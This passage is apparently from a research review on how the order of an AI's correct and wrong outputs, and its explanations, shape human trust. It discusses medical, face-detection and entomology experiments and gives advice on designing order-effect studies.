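Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 prescription cases each. The students divided 100 percentage points among five possible treatments. They then received advice from GPT-4o, with or without its reasoning, and could change their answers. The advice came from a bank of 817 cases in which GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time. On similar questions without AI, the students were right 61.7% of the time.

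Khanna and colleagues used the changes in the students' answers to work out how accurate they were treating the AI as being. Let p be the probability a student gives a treatment before the AI recommends it, and q the probability she gives it afterwards. If she follows Bayes' rule and thinks the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four treatments, the accuracy m that she attributes to the AI satisfies

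m / (1 − m) = q(1 − p) / (4p(1 − q))

For example, a student who moves from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. Had she used the true figure of 73%, she would have moved to about 82%. (Khanna and colleagues use the same example and put the implied accuracy at about 85%, but their formula gives 77%.)

| Advice | Implied accuracy, unexplained | Implied accuracy, explained | Probability given to the right treatment, unexplained | Probability given to the right treatment, explained |
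|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83.9% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations gave both correct and wrong advice more influence. Because the advice was usually correct, the explanations still improved the students' answers overall by about 3.3 percentage points.

Explanations accounted for less than half of the excess trust. Averaged over all the advice, students treated the AI as about 82% accurate without explanations and 86% accurate with them. The comparison with the AI's average accuracy of 73% also ignores any useful medical information in an explanation. A student who reads that a patient's blood fats are far above the recommended limit, for example, may have good reason to change her mind by more than that accuracy alone justifies.

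In the study by Khanna and colleagues, students gave correct advice more weight than wrong advice. The difference in implied accuracy was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 points with them. This suggests that students could tell helpful explanations from misleading ones to some extent, although the researchers argue that they could not.

Students who had the right answer before the AI gave them a wrong one are the most relevant to order effects, because they were best placed to notice the error. After seeing the wrong advice, they still gave the right treatment a probability of 35.7% if the advice came without an explanation, but only 21.3% if it came with one. If nobody corrects them, many of these students will probably remember the AI's error as a case where it helped them.

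### How clinicians responded to different explanations

The form of the explanation seems to matter a lot. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases in November and December 2025. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw real output from GPT-4 in one of three forms. The table below shows how often the AI was right and how often the radiologists agreed with it. The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

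| Form of the advice | AI correct | Same diagnosis when the AI was right | Same diagnosis when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

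Part of that second advantage may come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right in one more case out of 20. That case could account for up to five points of the difference, if everyone in one group got it right and everyone in the other got it wrong. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, though this also removed many of the cases where the form could have mattered most.

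Radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the AI's errors, and it does look much better for this than the ranked list. However, its clearest advantage over the brief answer was that radiologists accepted correct advice slightly more often.

Worryingly, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its first diagnosis in most of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Perhaps a list of five possibilities looked complete, so they stopped considering others. However, the AI made its mistakes on different cases in each group, so some of the list's mistakes may have been more believable.

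Even an explanation that clearly exposes an AI's bad reasoning may not help. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an earlier study in which Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

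The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, highlighting the areas that most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, they highlighted signs such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The biased models still reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recover the lost accuracy. A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

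The clinicians may not have understood what the heatmaps meant. They could recognize a bright patch over a bone as evidence of bad reasoning only if they knew that it marked what the model used, and medical training doesn't necessarily teach this.

Some explanations hardly change how much AI advice influences experts. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses chosen by 86 intensive-care doctors, but adding a simple explanation of which patient details mattered most did not increase this influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions.

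*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a similar result from an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the model, but this further improvement was not significant. If an explanation doesn't change how people treat individual outputs, there is little reason to expect it to change the effect of order.

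### Two rival predictions

These results suggest two opposite ways in which explanations could affect a bad first impression:

- A persuasive explanation hides early errors. A reviewer who would have doubted a wrong label accepts it because the reasons sound convincing, so she doesn't form a bad impression and order matters less.
- A revealing explanation exposes early errors. An entomologist sees that the classifier has called a fly a bee because of the flower behind it. She is now certain that the label is wrong, so she forms a worse impression and order matters more.

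The four-output example of primacy from earlier, in which the weights halve at every step, shows how large the difference might be. Suppose a reviewer sees two correct outputs and two errors, but notices only some of the errors and counts the rest as correct. Her average final trust would be:

| Share of errors she notices | Correct-first | Wrong-first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.695 | 0.561 | 0.134 |
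| 75% | 0.665 | 0.463 | 0.202 |
| 90% | 0.647 | 0.405 | 0.242 |

The order effect is proportional to the share of the AI's errors that the expert notices. If she would notice 75% of them without an explanation, a persuasive explanation that lowered this to 50% would shrink the effect by a third, and one that made errors easier to spot and raised it to 90% would increase the effect by a fifth.

A smaller order effect is not always an improvement. In this example, the AI is right half the time, but the reviewer who notices only half of its errors finishes with trust above 0.5 in both orders. Researchers who measured only the gap between the two orders might conclude that the persuasive explanation made her less biased, when it mainly made her worse at finding errors.

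The prediction that persuasive explanations hide errors assumes that reviewers don't learn the right answers. If they get feedback after every case, an explanation can't hide an error for long. It might even increase the loss of trust, because someone who accepted a confident argument may feel misled when it turns out to be wrong. In Kox's drone experiment, trust fell less when the agent had reported uncertainty before it failed, so a confident explanation could plausibly make trust fall further.

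Explanations of later, correct outputs may help to undo a bad first impression. An entomologist might dismiss a correct label as luck, but this is harder to do if the classifier has highlighted the wing marking she would have used herself. The same kind of explanation could therefore strengthen a bad first impression at the start and make it easier to correct later.

The persuasive prediction currently has more support, at least for fluent written explanations without feedback. Students in Khanna and colleagues' study gave explained errors more weight than unexplained ones, and radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study often followed wrong diagnoses from a ranked list. There is much less evidence that explanations help trained people notice errors they would otherwise have missed. But these experiments measured how people used individual pieces of advice, so they don't show whether explanations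 would change people's opinion of the AI after a long series of predictions.

None of the experiments discussed here varied order, explanations and expertise together. The kitchen experiment varied order and explanations in a task that required no expertise. The entomology experiment varied order and training but showed everyone explanations. The medical experiments varied explanations but didn't test order. In Pesenti and colleagues' face-detection experiments, participants judged the explanation itself, so every version included one.

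An experiment that combined all three could distinguish the two predictions if it also recorded which errors each person noticed. If explanations persuade people to accept wrong labels, they should shrink the order effect mainly among trained people, since novices already miss many of the errors. If explanations reveal errors, they could affect novices most, because novices might begin to show an order effect once they could see which labels were wrong.

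## Why do some experiments find little or no order effect?

Some experiments probably find little or no order effect because their two orders differ less sharply. The trained entomology participants saw all the correct labels in one block and all the errors in another. In two experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, with 713 people in total, a simulated AI model made some errors in every part of the series. Order made no difference to people's final opinion of the model and little difference to how they treated its outputs.

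But these experiments also differ in who took part, how visible the errors were and what people had to do. Researchers have tested hardly any of these differences separately, so it is hard to say how much each one matters.

### A model that improves or gets worse

Pesenti and colleagues wanted to know whether order effects would cause problems for explanatory interactive learning. In this method, an AI model shows a user some of its outputs with explanations, the user corrects the bad explanations, and the developers use the corrections to update the model. If seeing incorrect predictions early changed how people made corrections, it could also affect the updated model.

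In Experiment 1, 359 people recruited online each saw 40 heavily blurred photographs of a face. A box on each photograph showed where the model had supposedly detected the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Of the 40 boxes, 24 were exactly right, 8 overlapped the correct position by a quarter, and 8 missed the face completely. The model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

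The researchers measured agreement as the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covered. A participant who moved every wrong box exactly onto the face would still have an average agreement of 0.125 with the wrong boxes, because half of those boxes partly overlapped the face.

| Measure | Improving model | Constant model | Worsening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
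| Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Closing questionnaire (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

Closing opinions of the improving and worsening models were almost identical, differing by 0.07 points (p = 0.909). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.19 to 0.33. Order also made almost no difference to how accurately people located the faces overall.

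Pesenti and colleagues' questionnaire had people rate how far they agreed with four statements: that they were confident in the model, that its outputs were predictable, that it was reliable, and that it could do the task better than a novice. It didn't measure perceived accuracy in the sense of the share of outputs people thought were correct.

The only clear difference was on difficult images, where people who started with many errors agreed less with wrong boxes (0.19 against 0.24). If participants had either left each wrong box alone or moved it exactly onto the face, these figures would mean they left about 7% of the boxes in place after a bad start and 13% after a good one. These percentages are rough, because people often missed the face on difficult images.

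Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, but an unbiased reviewer might behave the same way. The improving model made 12 of its 16 errors in the first half, when its record was poor, while the worsening model made 12 of its 16 in the second half, after a good start. If an unbiased reviewer noticed every error, her estimate of the model's accuracy just before each wrong box would average about 0.45 for the improving model, 0.58 for the constant one and 0.68 for the worsening one. She would therefore have good reason to be more suspicious of a doubtful box from the improving model.

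### A supposed update between sessions

Experiment 2 avoided this problem by giving everyone the same second session. Its 354 participants first evaluated 40 images from a model that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate. They then waited five seconds while the researchers supposedly updated the model with feedback from all users. In the second session, everyone saw the same 40 images in the same order, and the model was 60% accurate.

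The first session left no clear trace in people's agreement with the model or in their opinion of it:

| Accuracy in the first session | Agreement in the second session | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.63 | 3.38 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 3.43 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 3.34 |

The questionnaire scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.821). People who had started with the worst model were slightly less accurate when correcting wrong boxes (0.68, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 in the other groups), but Pesenti and colleagues caution that this could be noise.

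One possible explanation is that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. This would be sensible. An unbiased reviewer who treated all 80 outputs as evidence about the same model would finish with estimates of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 in the three groups. If she discarded the first session, her final estimate would be 0.60 in all three.

The experiment doesn't show whether the announcement caused a reset, because every group heard about an update. The first session might instead have lost its influence because people give more weight to recent outputs. At the discount of 0.9 per output used in the earlier example, an output from 40 images ago has less than 2% of the weight of the latest one. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a group that went straight on to the second set of images with no mention of an update.

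We also don't know how much people's opinions of the model differed before the supposed update. To check this, Pesenti and colleagues compared agreement with the model in the first session, which averaged 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 for the three levels of accuracy. But agreement would rise with accuracy even if people ignored the model, because a more accurate model's boxes are more often where the faces are. A person who ignored the model and always marked the face perfectly would have scored 0.51, 0.68 and 0.84. The check therefore confirms that the boxes differed, but not that people thought differently about the model.

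### People who corrected a face detector

Pesenti and colleagues based their task on an earlier experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), reported in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. In that experiment, 153 participants recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs reviewed a simulated face detector's results on 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30. The detector made 18 errors in every condition, but its accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 80% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

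About half of the participants corrected the detector's errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told them the detector would learn from their corrections between rounds, although it never did. The other participants only said whether each output was right or wrong, and were told their answers would go to the researchers.

People who made corrections trusted the detector less, by about 0.45 standard deviations (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01), and thought it was less accurate. Whether its accuracy rose or fell had no significant effect on trust, and making corrections lowered trust similarly in both cases.

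People evidently noticed the change in accuracy but didn't carry it into their final trust. When asked how much the system had changed, those who saw it improve answered about 1.9 standard deviations more positively than those who saw it get worse.

Participants estimated only the accuracy of the round they had just finished, so their estimates can't show whether order affected their overall opinion. The size of their errors did depend on both the round and the direction of change (F(4,294) = 38.19, p < 0.001). Impressions from earlier rounds may have carried over, but participants could also have guessed about 80% every time, which would be too high for a bad round and too low for a good one.

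The experiment is weak evidence that order can stop mattering even when people haven't heard about an update. Participants who made no corrections didn't expect the detector to change, yet Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that order affected them differently from participants who made corrections. However, each combination of order and task had only about 25 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

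### How sharply the orders differ

If each output simply adds to or subtracts from the final opinion according to its position, milder contrasts between early and late accuracy should produce smaller order effects. Suppose the first half of a series has a total weight f in the final opinion and the second half a total weight g. With all-correct and all-wrong halves, the two orders end f − g apart. With accuracies of 80% and 40%, they end this far apart:

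(0.8f + 0.4g) − (0.4f + 0.8g) = 0.4(f − g)

Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment should therefore produce only 40% of the order effect that pure blocks would. Honeycutt and colleagues' three rounds should produce about 18% if the weights change steadily from the first output to the last.

The entomology experiment's closing questionnaire showed an estimated gap of 0.6 standard deviations among trained people. The next table shows, in standard deviations, the gap the other experiments should produce if their participants were equally susceptible and, in the last column, the approximate 95% margin of error for comparing two orders, based on group size.

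| Experiment | Accuracy in the good-start order | Expected gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entomology, trained people | 100%, then 0% | 0.6 | ±0.5 |
| Pesenti and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 80%, then 40% | 0.24 | ±0.25 |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | 90%, 80%, then 70% | 0.11 | ±0.4 |

Neither of the face experiments could reliably detect a gap of the expected size. Pesenti and colleagues' result of 0.07 has a confidence interval that extends to about 0.3, so it is compatible with 0.24. The questionnaire results that seem to conflict may therefore be consistent.

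The entomology experiment found a much larger gap in perceived accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations, which would shrink to 0.56 in Pesenti and colleagues' design. Their questionnaire results rule out a gap that large, but the researchers never asked participants to estimate the AI's accuracy.

Mixing correct and incorrect predictions might weaken order effects even more than this calculation suggests, because people are less likely to dismiss later correct predictions if they haven't seen a long run of errors.

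No experiment discussed here has randomly assigned people to pure or mixed blocks while keeping the items and overall accuracy the same. Such an experiment would be simple to run and probably the most useful for explaining the conflicting results.

### Visible errors and expert participants

Pesenti and colleagues blurred their photographs partly because they thought obvious errors might hide order effects. When a box is clearly beside the face, people will move it whatever they think of the model. Their general opinion of the model should matter more when they can't tell whether a box is right. This fits the finding that order affected agreement only on difficult images.

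People also have to notice errors to form a bad opinion of the AI, so an order effect on behaviour may be strongest when the early errors are obvious and the later outputs are ambiguous. Pesenti and colleagues tested only part of this. Every participant saw the same mixture of easy and difficult images, so the study shows how people treated each kind of image, but not whether obvious early errors had a larger effect than subtle ones.

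There are reasons to doubt that the effects were small because the participants weren't experts. Nearly everyone is an expert at finding faces in clear photographs, and Honeycutt and colleagues excluded people who misjudged more than a quarter of either the correct outputs or the errors. The kitchen-policy experiment also found order effects among students with no special training.

Expertise could still matter if professionals take certain mistakes more seriously. But only the entomology experiment compared order effects in people with and without training, and it couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of being able to see errors.

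### Time limits and corrections

The six-second limit could have weakened the order effect, because people who are busy looking for a face may not keep track of how often the model is wrong. But it could also have strengthened the effect, since people may rely more on their general opinion of the model when they don't have time to examine each box.

None of these experiments varied both the time limit and the order of errors. The closest evidence is from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which randomly varied how long people had for each decision to test whether extra time helped them move away from an AI's wrong answer. This isolates the effect of time on anchoring to a single answer, but doesn't show whether time changes the influence of earlier errors.

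The best evidence is on whether correcting errors matters, because Honeycutt and colleagues randomly assigned people to correct errors or only judge them, and also varied the order. They found no difference between the two groups in how order affected trust. Correcting therefore doesn't explain their null result, although they could have missed a small influence.

The 2020 experiment left unclear whether trust fell because people corrected the detector or because they were disappointed that it hadn't learned from them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these explanations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, using 107 people and a detector that was always 80% accurate. Believing that the detector was learning made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy.

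Making corrections had no significant effect on trust this time, although the summary says it lowered trust. The reported p-value for perceived accuracy was 0.050, but the published F value of 3.71 corresponds to about 0.057. People who made corrections did think the detector had become worse (p < 0.05). The experiment isn't an independent replication, because two of its four groups came from the 2020 data.

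The researchers dropped the rising and falling accuracy from this version, so it does not test order again, but it does show that opinions can drift when a system's accuracy stays the same. Perceived accuracy fell over the three rounds of photographs. It rose in two further experiments, in which 144 online workers and 94 university students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages by subject. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that missed faces look like clear mistakes, while people may come to accept a text classifier's reasoning as they get used to it. In a study with only one sequence, this kind of drift could be mistaken for an order effect.

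### Sample size and individual differences

Small samples can't explain Pesenti and colleagues' results, since they had about 119 people in each order, compared with 27 or 28 trained people in the entomology experiment. It is a little worrying that the largest effects come from the smallest groups, because small studies give less precise estimates and need a large observed difference to reach significance. Their significant results therefore tend to exaggerate the true effect.

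The best way to isolate the effect of sample size would be to repeat the same experiment with more people. *User Profiling in Human-AI Design* (Nourani, Hashky and Ragan, 2024) came close. It reused the kitchen-policy task and analysed data from 376 people, more than three times as many as before, but everyone saw explanations this time, and participants first answered questionnaires about their personality and their attitudes to AI.

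The researchers used the answers to sort people into groups with similar profiles, and concluded that people with different profiles may respond differently to the same first impression. If so, the average effect could be close to zero because people react in opposite ways. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiments, some participants may never have forgiven the early errors, while others may have been impressed by the improvement.

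### What people do and what they say

Pesenti and colleagues suggest their participants were unaware that order had affected how they treated the boxes. They also criticise the 2020 face-detection study for relying on questionnaires, which often predict behaviour poorly.

However, insensitive questionnaires can't explain the whole conflict, because the entomology experiment found its large effects in people's ratings and estimates. The kitchen-policy experiment found effects in both people's decisions and their estimates of the model's accuracy. The behavioural effect on difficult images isn't necessarily small either. If the published spreads describe differences between participants, the gap of 0.05 is about half a standard deviation, which would be similar to the effects in the kitchen-policy experiment.

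Pesenti and colleagues measured behaviour and opinions in the same people, but they didn't isolate the difference between the two. In the first experiment, they measured agreement throughout but asked for opinions only at the end, after everyone had seen the same outputs. In the second, agreement also came from a session that was identical for everyone, and neither measure showed a clear effect of order.

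*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that recent reviews have found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions. Experiments would compare the orders of predictions more fairly if they ended every sequence with the same few ambiguous outputs, recorded how people responded to them, and asked for people's opinion of the system immediately afterwards.

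## How can an experiment detect an order effect?

An experiment can detect an order effect by showing each group the same AI outputs in a different order, then comparing how the groups treat an identical final set. None of the experiments described so far has every part of this design. Pesenti and colleagues came closest. In their first experiment, all groups saw the same number of errors but did not end with the same block of outputs. In their second, the groups shared a final session but had seen different numbers of errors before it.

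### A reference design

Suppose researchers want to test entomologists with an insect classifier. They prepare 56 labelled photographs and randomly assign each entomologist to see them in one of three orders.

| Group | Outputs 1–20 | Outputs 21–40 | Outputs 41–56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-first | 20 correct | 20 wrong | 8 correct, 8 wrong |
| Wrong-first | 20 wrong | 20 correct | 8 correct, 8 wrong |
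| Evenly mixed | 10 correct, 10 wrong | 10 correct, 10 wrong | 8 correct, 8 wrong |

Everyone sees the last 16 outputs, the closing block, in the same order. The researchers say at the start that the program will not change, so participants have no good reason to favour recent labels. Participants accept or reject every label, but the researchers compare the groups only on the closing block.

By output 40, each of the three groups has seen 20 correct labels and 20 errors, so an unbiased reviewer in any group would estimate the program's accuracy at 0.5. The closing labels are also the same for every group, so a difference between the groups on those labels can't be due to one group having seen more errors or harder photographs.

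Random assignment gives entomologists who already distrust AI the same chance of being placed in any group. Small groups can still end up unbalanced, as they did for experience in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, so it is worth recording participants' experience and attitudes to AI before they start labelling.

The mixed group shows which sequence changed people's judgement. Suppose the correct-first group accepts 60% of the closing labels and the wrong-first group accepts 50%. If the mixed group also accepts 50%, seeing correct predictions first made people accept more labels. If it accepts 60%, seeing wrong predictions first made people accept fewer. The researchers should spread the errors evenly, for example by making two in every four outputs wrong, because a random shuffle sometimes puts most of the errors early.

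The closing block shouldn't be long, because it gives people new evidence that can erase the order effect. In the belief-adjustment model, each further output shrinks the gap between the groups. If people's sensitivity to each output is 0.02, their answers to the last 12 closing outputs still show about 83% of the gap at output 40. With a sensitivity of 0.3, they show only 7%. A null result could therefore mean that order never mattered or that its effect faded within a few outputs.

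The experiment has to vary the order between people because nobody can form a first impression of the same program twice. An entomologist who has seen the correct labels first can't start over with the errors and an open mind. A break of a few weeks might make her forget the photographs, but she could easily remember that the program was bad.

### Why each photograph needs two labels

If a photograph always has a wrong label, researchers can't separate the effect of the error from the effect of the photograph. The animal in it might be harder to identify than the others, or more memorable. Researchers can avoid this problem by preparing a correct label and a plausible wrong label for each photograph, then showing each version to half the participants assigned to each order.

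Pesenti and colleagues appear to have shown everyone the same box on each image in their first experiment. Their test of whether people agreed more with correct boxes than with wrong ones has 36 degrees of freedom, which is 40 images minus the four combinations of correctness and difficulty. The comparison between correct and wrong boxes therefore depends on 24 images of one kind and 16 of the other, even though 359 people took part. The small number of images matters less for comparing orders, because all groups saw the same images.

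Everyone in a group also saw the images in the same sequence, which was shuffled once for that group. If a very obvious error came just before several ambiguous images in one group's sequence, it could have affected all of that group's participants. Using several sequences for each type of order would prevent one such coincidence from looking like an order effect. The next section, on counterbalancing, covers how to choose the sequences.

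Giving each photograph both a correct and a wrong label normally means simulating the AI, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real model to see how pathology professionals respond to realistic errors. One compromise would be to train two real models that fail on different images and take the correct and wrong labels from them.

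### Practice, fatigue and difficulty

People who see the correct predictions first reach the errors later, when they have had more practice and are more tired. Practice would help them catch errors and tiredness would make them miss some, even if their opinion of the program never changed.

Practice may have affected the results of Pesenti and colleagues' first experiment. When the model's boxes were wrong, people whose model got worse placed their own boxes slightly more accurately than people whose model stayed constant (0.70 against 0.67). The researchers suggest that the first group met most of the errors after gaining confidence with the task, but say the difference could also be noise. In the reference design, everyone reaches the closing block after 40 labels, so practice and tiredness should be about equal across groups.

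Practice can also complicate a comparison of work with and without AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. Their average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. Since everyone worked alone first, some of this improvement could have come from practice.

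A separate problem arises if the photographs get harder during the session, because late errors will then also be errors on hard photographs. The simplest remedy is to put the same mix of easy and hard photographs in each part of the series.

Researchers who also want to study the difficulty of the errors can vary it separately from timing. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the tool failed either the easy tasks or the hard ones, and the series ran either from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Errors came early when the series began with the tasks the tool failed, and late otherwise. The early-error and late-error conditions therefore both included errors on easy and hard tasks, and series that ran in each direction. However, Anthis and colleagues point out that errors on easy tasks were less humanlike, so easy and hard errors may have differed in more than difficulty.

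### The influence of the previous case

People's judgement of one case can depend on the case just before it, and this effect can be mistaken for a lasting opinion of the AI. In correct-first and wrong-first sequences of 40 outputs, 38 of the 39 outputs after the first are correct or incorrect to match the output before them. In a mixed sequence, about half do. Any tendency to repeat or reverse the last answer will therefore affect the groups differently.

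Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) found in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* that radiologists' judgements of a lesion shifted towards the lesion they had seen before it. The experiment involved no AI. Thirteen radiologists, recruited at a conference in 2019, completed it. On each of 255 trials, they saw a simulated lesion on part of a mammogram for half a second and then adjusted a shape to match it. Their answers shifted about 13% of the way towards the previous lesion. The lesion two images back also had some influence, but the one three images back had no clear effect. Students with no medical training showed a similar shift.

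The pattern also appears with real medical images. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 756,000 decisions by 1,137 app users, mostly medical students, who classified skin lesions as benign or malignant without AI advice. The error rate rose by up to 4.1 percentage points when the previous image was moderately similar to the current one. The estimated effect on errors fell from 3.1 points for the previous image to 0.6 points for the one four images back.

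Other professionals show the opposite tendency. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, estimated that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Loan officers in India, who reviewed files in random order, also tended to alternate between approving and rejecting. Chen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after one approval they expect a weaker case. They can't rule out that a strong case makes the next one look worse.

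The tendency to alternate was stronger after two or more decisions in the same direction. This is a particular concern for order experiments, which contain very long streaks. After accepting 15 correct labels in a row, an entomologist might feel that an error is due and reject the next label, or she might keep accepting out of habit. Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, it is safer to design the experiment to avoid this bias than to correct for it afterwards.

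The closing block largely controls for the immediately preceding output, because every closing output except the first follows the same output in all groups. The first follows an error in the correct-first group and a correct label in the wrong-first group. Researchers can exclude the first four closing outputs from the main analysis, since most of the effect in Ren and colleagues' data fades within that span. That leaves 12 scored outputs, six correct and six wrong.

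Manassi et al. and Ren et al. also checked whether the next image appeared to influence the current answer. It can't, so an apparent influence means something is wrong with the analysis. This check works in a mixed order, where people can't predict the next output. In a block of errors, the next output is nearly always another error, so it would appear to predict the current answer even if the analysis were sound.

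### Willingness to agree and ability to tell right from wrong

Someone who accepts more of an AI's outputs might trust it more, or she might have become worse at spotting its errors. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by using both how often she accepts correct outputs and how often she accepts wrong ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to AI by counting the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Then

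d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The first quantity, d′, measures how well a person tells correct outputs from wrong ones. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she needs before she agrees with an output, and a negative c means that she leans towards agreeing.

An experiment in which half of the scored outputs are correct might produce these three groups. The third is for contrast.

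| Group | Agrees with correct outputs | Agrees with wrong outputs | Overall agreement | Right decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-first | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Wrong-first | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Poor discrimination | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |

Order has changed how willing people are to agree, but has barely changed how well they tell correct outputs from errors. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss this, because both groups make the right decision 70% of the time. The correct-first group accepts more correct outputs but also more errors. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would miss a different effect. Agreement is 0.50 in both of the last two rows, although one group is much better at telling correct outputs from errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism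 of research that relies on accuracy and agreement alone.

If accepting an error is as bad as rejecting a correct label, the correct-first group's criterion would suit a program that is right about 58% of the time. The wrong-first group's criterion would suit the actual program, which is right 50% of the time.

For studies of reliance, *Beyond AI advice* counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. If researchers don't collect first answers, d′ still measures how well people separate correct labels from errors, but it partly reflects their own knowledge of insects.

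The usual formulas also assume that the evidence for correct outputs varies as much as the evidence for wrong ones. If it doesn't, a change in willingness alone can change d′ slightly, so a difference as small as the one between 1.09 and 1.05 is little evidence of a change in the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

### A model of every answer

Averages for each group ignore the fact that some people accept almost anything and some labels look more convincing than others. A mixed-effects model allows for both. It combines fixed effects, which are the differences the researchers want to estimate, with random effects for the particular people and images in the study. For the correct-first and wrong-first groups, the model is

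z(probability of agreeing) = β₀ + β₁ × order + β₂ × correctness + β₃ × order × correctness + person + item

Order is coded as +½ for correct-first and −½ for wrong-first, and correctness as +½ for a correct output and −½ for a wrong one. The coefficients then correspond directly to signal detection measures. The values below come from the example above and ignore differences between people and items.

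| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 0.15 | People lean slightly towards agreeing, averaged over both orders |
| β₁ | 0.29 | People who saw correct outputs first are more willing to agree (the difference in −c) |
| β₂ | 1.07 | People agree more with correct outputs than with wrong ones (the average d′) |
| β₃ | 0.05 | People who saw correct outputs first discriminate very slightly better (the difference in d′) |

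The person term is how much more or less readily someone agrees than the average participant. The item term is how much more or less readily participants agree on a given photograph than on the average one. Adding the mixed group requires another order term and its interaction with correctness.

If researchers code with 0 and 1 instead of −½ and +½, β₁ becomes the effect of order for wrong outputs only. A reader who mistakes it for the average effect could draw the wrong conclusion, especially if the interaction is large.

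Choudhury and colleagues used a similar model for trust ratings, without an order term of this kind. In that model, trust was lower for wrong recommendations, as described earlier, and 0.47 points lower on cases that the participant found harder. Fixed effects explained about 18% of the variation in ratings, and differences between people and between cases explained another 32%. An analysis that ignored those differences would have treated the 1,428 ratings from 68 people as independent.

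However, random terms can't separate the effects of confounded variables. Case, position and correctness varied together in that study, so the researchers describe the lower trust in wrong recommendations as an association and don't claim that correctness alone caused it.

The model should usually also let the effect of correctness vary from person to person (a random slope), because some entomologists will be much better than others at spotting errors. Suppose each person judges 20 correct and 20 wrong outputs, and the true effect of correctness varies between people with a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the noise in a single answer. A model without the random slope would produce a significant interaction between order and correctness about one time in five when none exists, instead of one time in twenty.

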